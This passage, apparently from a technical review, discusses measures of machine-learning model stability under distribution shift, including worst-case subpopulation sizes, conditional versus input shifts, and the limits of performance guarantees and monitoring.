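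The method only partly escapes the support limit. It can change a 59-year-old's recorded age to 65, but the person's outcome stays the same because Blanchet and colleagues do not allow changes to the outcome. The method is therefore better suited to studying errors in recorded data than to finding out how 65-year-olds fare. The result also depends on units: recording age in months instead of years makes the same change in age count 144 times as much toward the size of the shift. For neural networks, the search for the worst-case change is approximate, and if it misses that change, the model looks more stable than it is.

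In the main experiment, neural networks predicted whether Californians earned more than $50,000. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for altered inputs, gave the highest stability when the measure put a low penalty on corrupting data. Tilted training, which gives more weight to cases with high losses, did best when the penalty on reweighting data was low. The same pattern appeared in predictions of public health insurance and of deaths among COVID-19 patients in Brazil. These results confirm that the measure responds to the right properties, but they are weak evidence about performance after deployment because each training method targets nearly the same quantity that the measure scores.

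A version that lets only one feature change showed that the income models were unusually sensitive to the indicator for American Indians. The network's accuracy was 82% overall but only 72% for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. Adversarial training on that one indicator raised the group's accuracy considerably.

Users cannot tell from a combined score whether to retrain the model or repair the data. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce each kind of change separately on older data with known outcomes. In tests with simulated faults, this generally improved their estimates of the model's current performance and of the gain from repairs.

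### Worst-case subpopulations

Another way to limit a shift is to set a minimum size for the subpopulation, as in the sepsis analysis. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) defines α* as the smallest size at which even the worst subpopulation has an acceptable average loss. A low α* is good. With a loss threshold of 10%, we calculate that α* is 50% for model C in the first table, 37.5% for model B and 15% for model D.

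This order differs from the KL order, in which B is more stable than D. Model D does badly on 1% of people, and its error rate reaches 10% only if that group becomes 6.6 times as common. This adds little KL divergence because the group remains small, but only a small subpopulation can make a group that much more common. The KL measure is therefore better for users who worry about a rare group suddenly becoming common. An α* is easier to explain, and there may be a natural size to compare it with. For a model that chooses doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues suggest 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

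*Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020) applies the same idea to the sign of a treatment effect. In its example, effects are normal with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The average effect is positive in the worst 90% of people, and by our calculation, leaving out the 5% with the most negative effects is enough to reverse the sign. The s-value is 0.995, so the result is fragile by both measures.

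Li and colleagues also argue that the estimator in the sepsis analysis fails to remove the first-order error from estimating the average loss in each group, and that the proof contains errors. The sepsis confidence interval may therefore be less reliable than it appeared.

Their own test used four models that sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. They evaluated the models on images from 2003 to 2013 and then checked them on images from 2016 to 2018.

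| Model | Loss, 2003–2013 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, 2003–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 61% | 56% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 61% | 53% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 59% | 51% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 61% | 53% |

On the earlier images, DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest loss in the worst subpopulations. On the later images, CLIP WiSE-FT was best, so the sign of the loss difference between the two models reversed. Choosing by the score gave the right model without using any later data. However, a random choice had a one in four chance of being right, and earlier studies had found that models based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, perform well under distribution shift.

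### Do changes in inputs explain the errors?

Yu and colleagues classify evaluation methods by whether they need labelled data, unlabelled data or no data from the new population. Stability scores need no such data, so an analyst can compute them before deployment but has to guess which parts of the distribution will change.

Most of the scores above let the inputs shift but assume that the distribution of the outcome given the inputs stays fixed. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) examined 169 pairs of populations in which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy, and split each loss with the method of Cai and colleagues from the first section. In 87% of the pairs, more than half of the loss came from a conditional shift, which is a change in the outcome given the inputs.

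They also trained thousands of models and checked how well accuracy in the original population predicted accuracy in the new one. In the table, an R² of 1 means a perfect linear prediction.

| Task and change of population | Share of loss from conditional shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older Californians (simulated) | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 60% | 0.04 |
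| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 62% | 0.38 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 100% | 0.51 |

Accuracy on the original data was a good guide to accuracy after the shift only when changes in the inputs caused most of the loss. The algorithms' ranking also changed from one conditional shift to another. The study did not test stability scores, but a score that accounts only for shifts in the inputs omits the main cause of most of these losses.

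*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expanded the study to 172 pairs and 45 methods in a 2025 revision. Conditional shifts were again the most common, and algorithms designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of model class and tuning mattered more than the kind or size of shift that the robust algorithms guarded against. This is also a reason to be cautious about stability scores, many of which use the same mathematical sets of shifts.

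Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. Among more than 100,000 models, those that were more robust to one shift tended to be more robust to others, which suggests that robustness is partly a general property of a model. The type of data may explain some of the disagreement. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* compares 7,650 pairs of populations and finds that conditional shifts are more common in tables, while changes in inputs dominate in images. Census answers omit much of what determines a person's income, whereas a photograph usually shows what the label describes.

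A predictive model may stay accurate even after a large change in its inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on foundation models for tables, reports shifts in data on incomes and hospital readmissions that did not reduce accuracy. A monitor that measures only the distance between populations will therefore raise false alarms.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) tests systems that answer only when they can meet a promised precision. In one test on requests to a virtual assistant, the share of requests outside its scope rose to 30%, and precision fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting could not help with conditional shifts, in which the correct answers change but the inputs do not. Monitoring with 2,000 probes detected a conditional shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time.

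Analysts can also try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data in the new population. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that existing methods rely entirely on the model under test, whose outputs become biased under the shifts for which an estimate is needed. It proposes adding a second model that generalizes well.

### Guarantees and warnings

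If a model's stability at threshold t is 0.021, its average loss stays below t in every population within a KL divergence of 0.021 of the original, provided the populations differ only in the ways the stability score covers. This is a mathematical fact, but using it requires a lower confidence bound on the stability and an upper bound on the new population's divergence from the original.

The second bound is hard to obtain because unlabelled data show only how far the inputs have shifted. The guarantee is also weak at realistic distances. Oregon's eligible population was 0.127 away from the insurance experiment on five characteristics alone. At that distance, an error rate that starts at 5% is only guaranteed to stay below about 19%.

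Guarantees based on other distances also require the user to know how far the new population is from the old one. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes covariate shift and bounds the new average loss by the old average loss plus a sensitivity constant times the Wasserstein distance. The bound holds only if someone supplies a valid limit on that distance. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) studies a "fragility measure" k, for which the loss exceeds a baseline by at most k times the distance. The loss therefore cannot reach t unless the distance is at least (t − baseline)/k.

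Without such a limit, a stability score is a guide to what to monitor. A low score for shifts in one variable is a good reason to monitor it, as the home visits in the health survey illustrate. There is little evidence that the scores also rank models correctly after deployment. The direct tests above cover only three models on one health survey, four on one set of images, and three policies in a simulated queue.

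Liu and colleagues found that even a small labelled sample from the new population helps a great deal. With 400 labelled cases, the 95% interval around an error rate of 5% extends about 2 percentage points either way, which is enough to tell 5% from 10%. Choosing between two models takes more labelled cases. If the models disagree on 3% of cases and differ in accuracy by one percentage point, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero only once the sample reaches about 1,150 cases.
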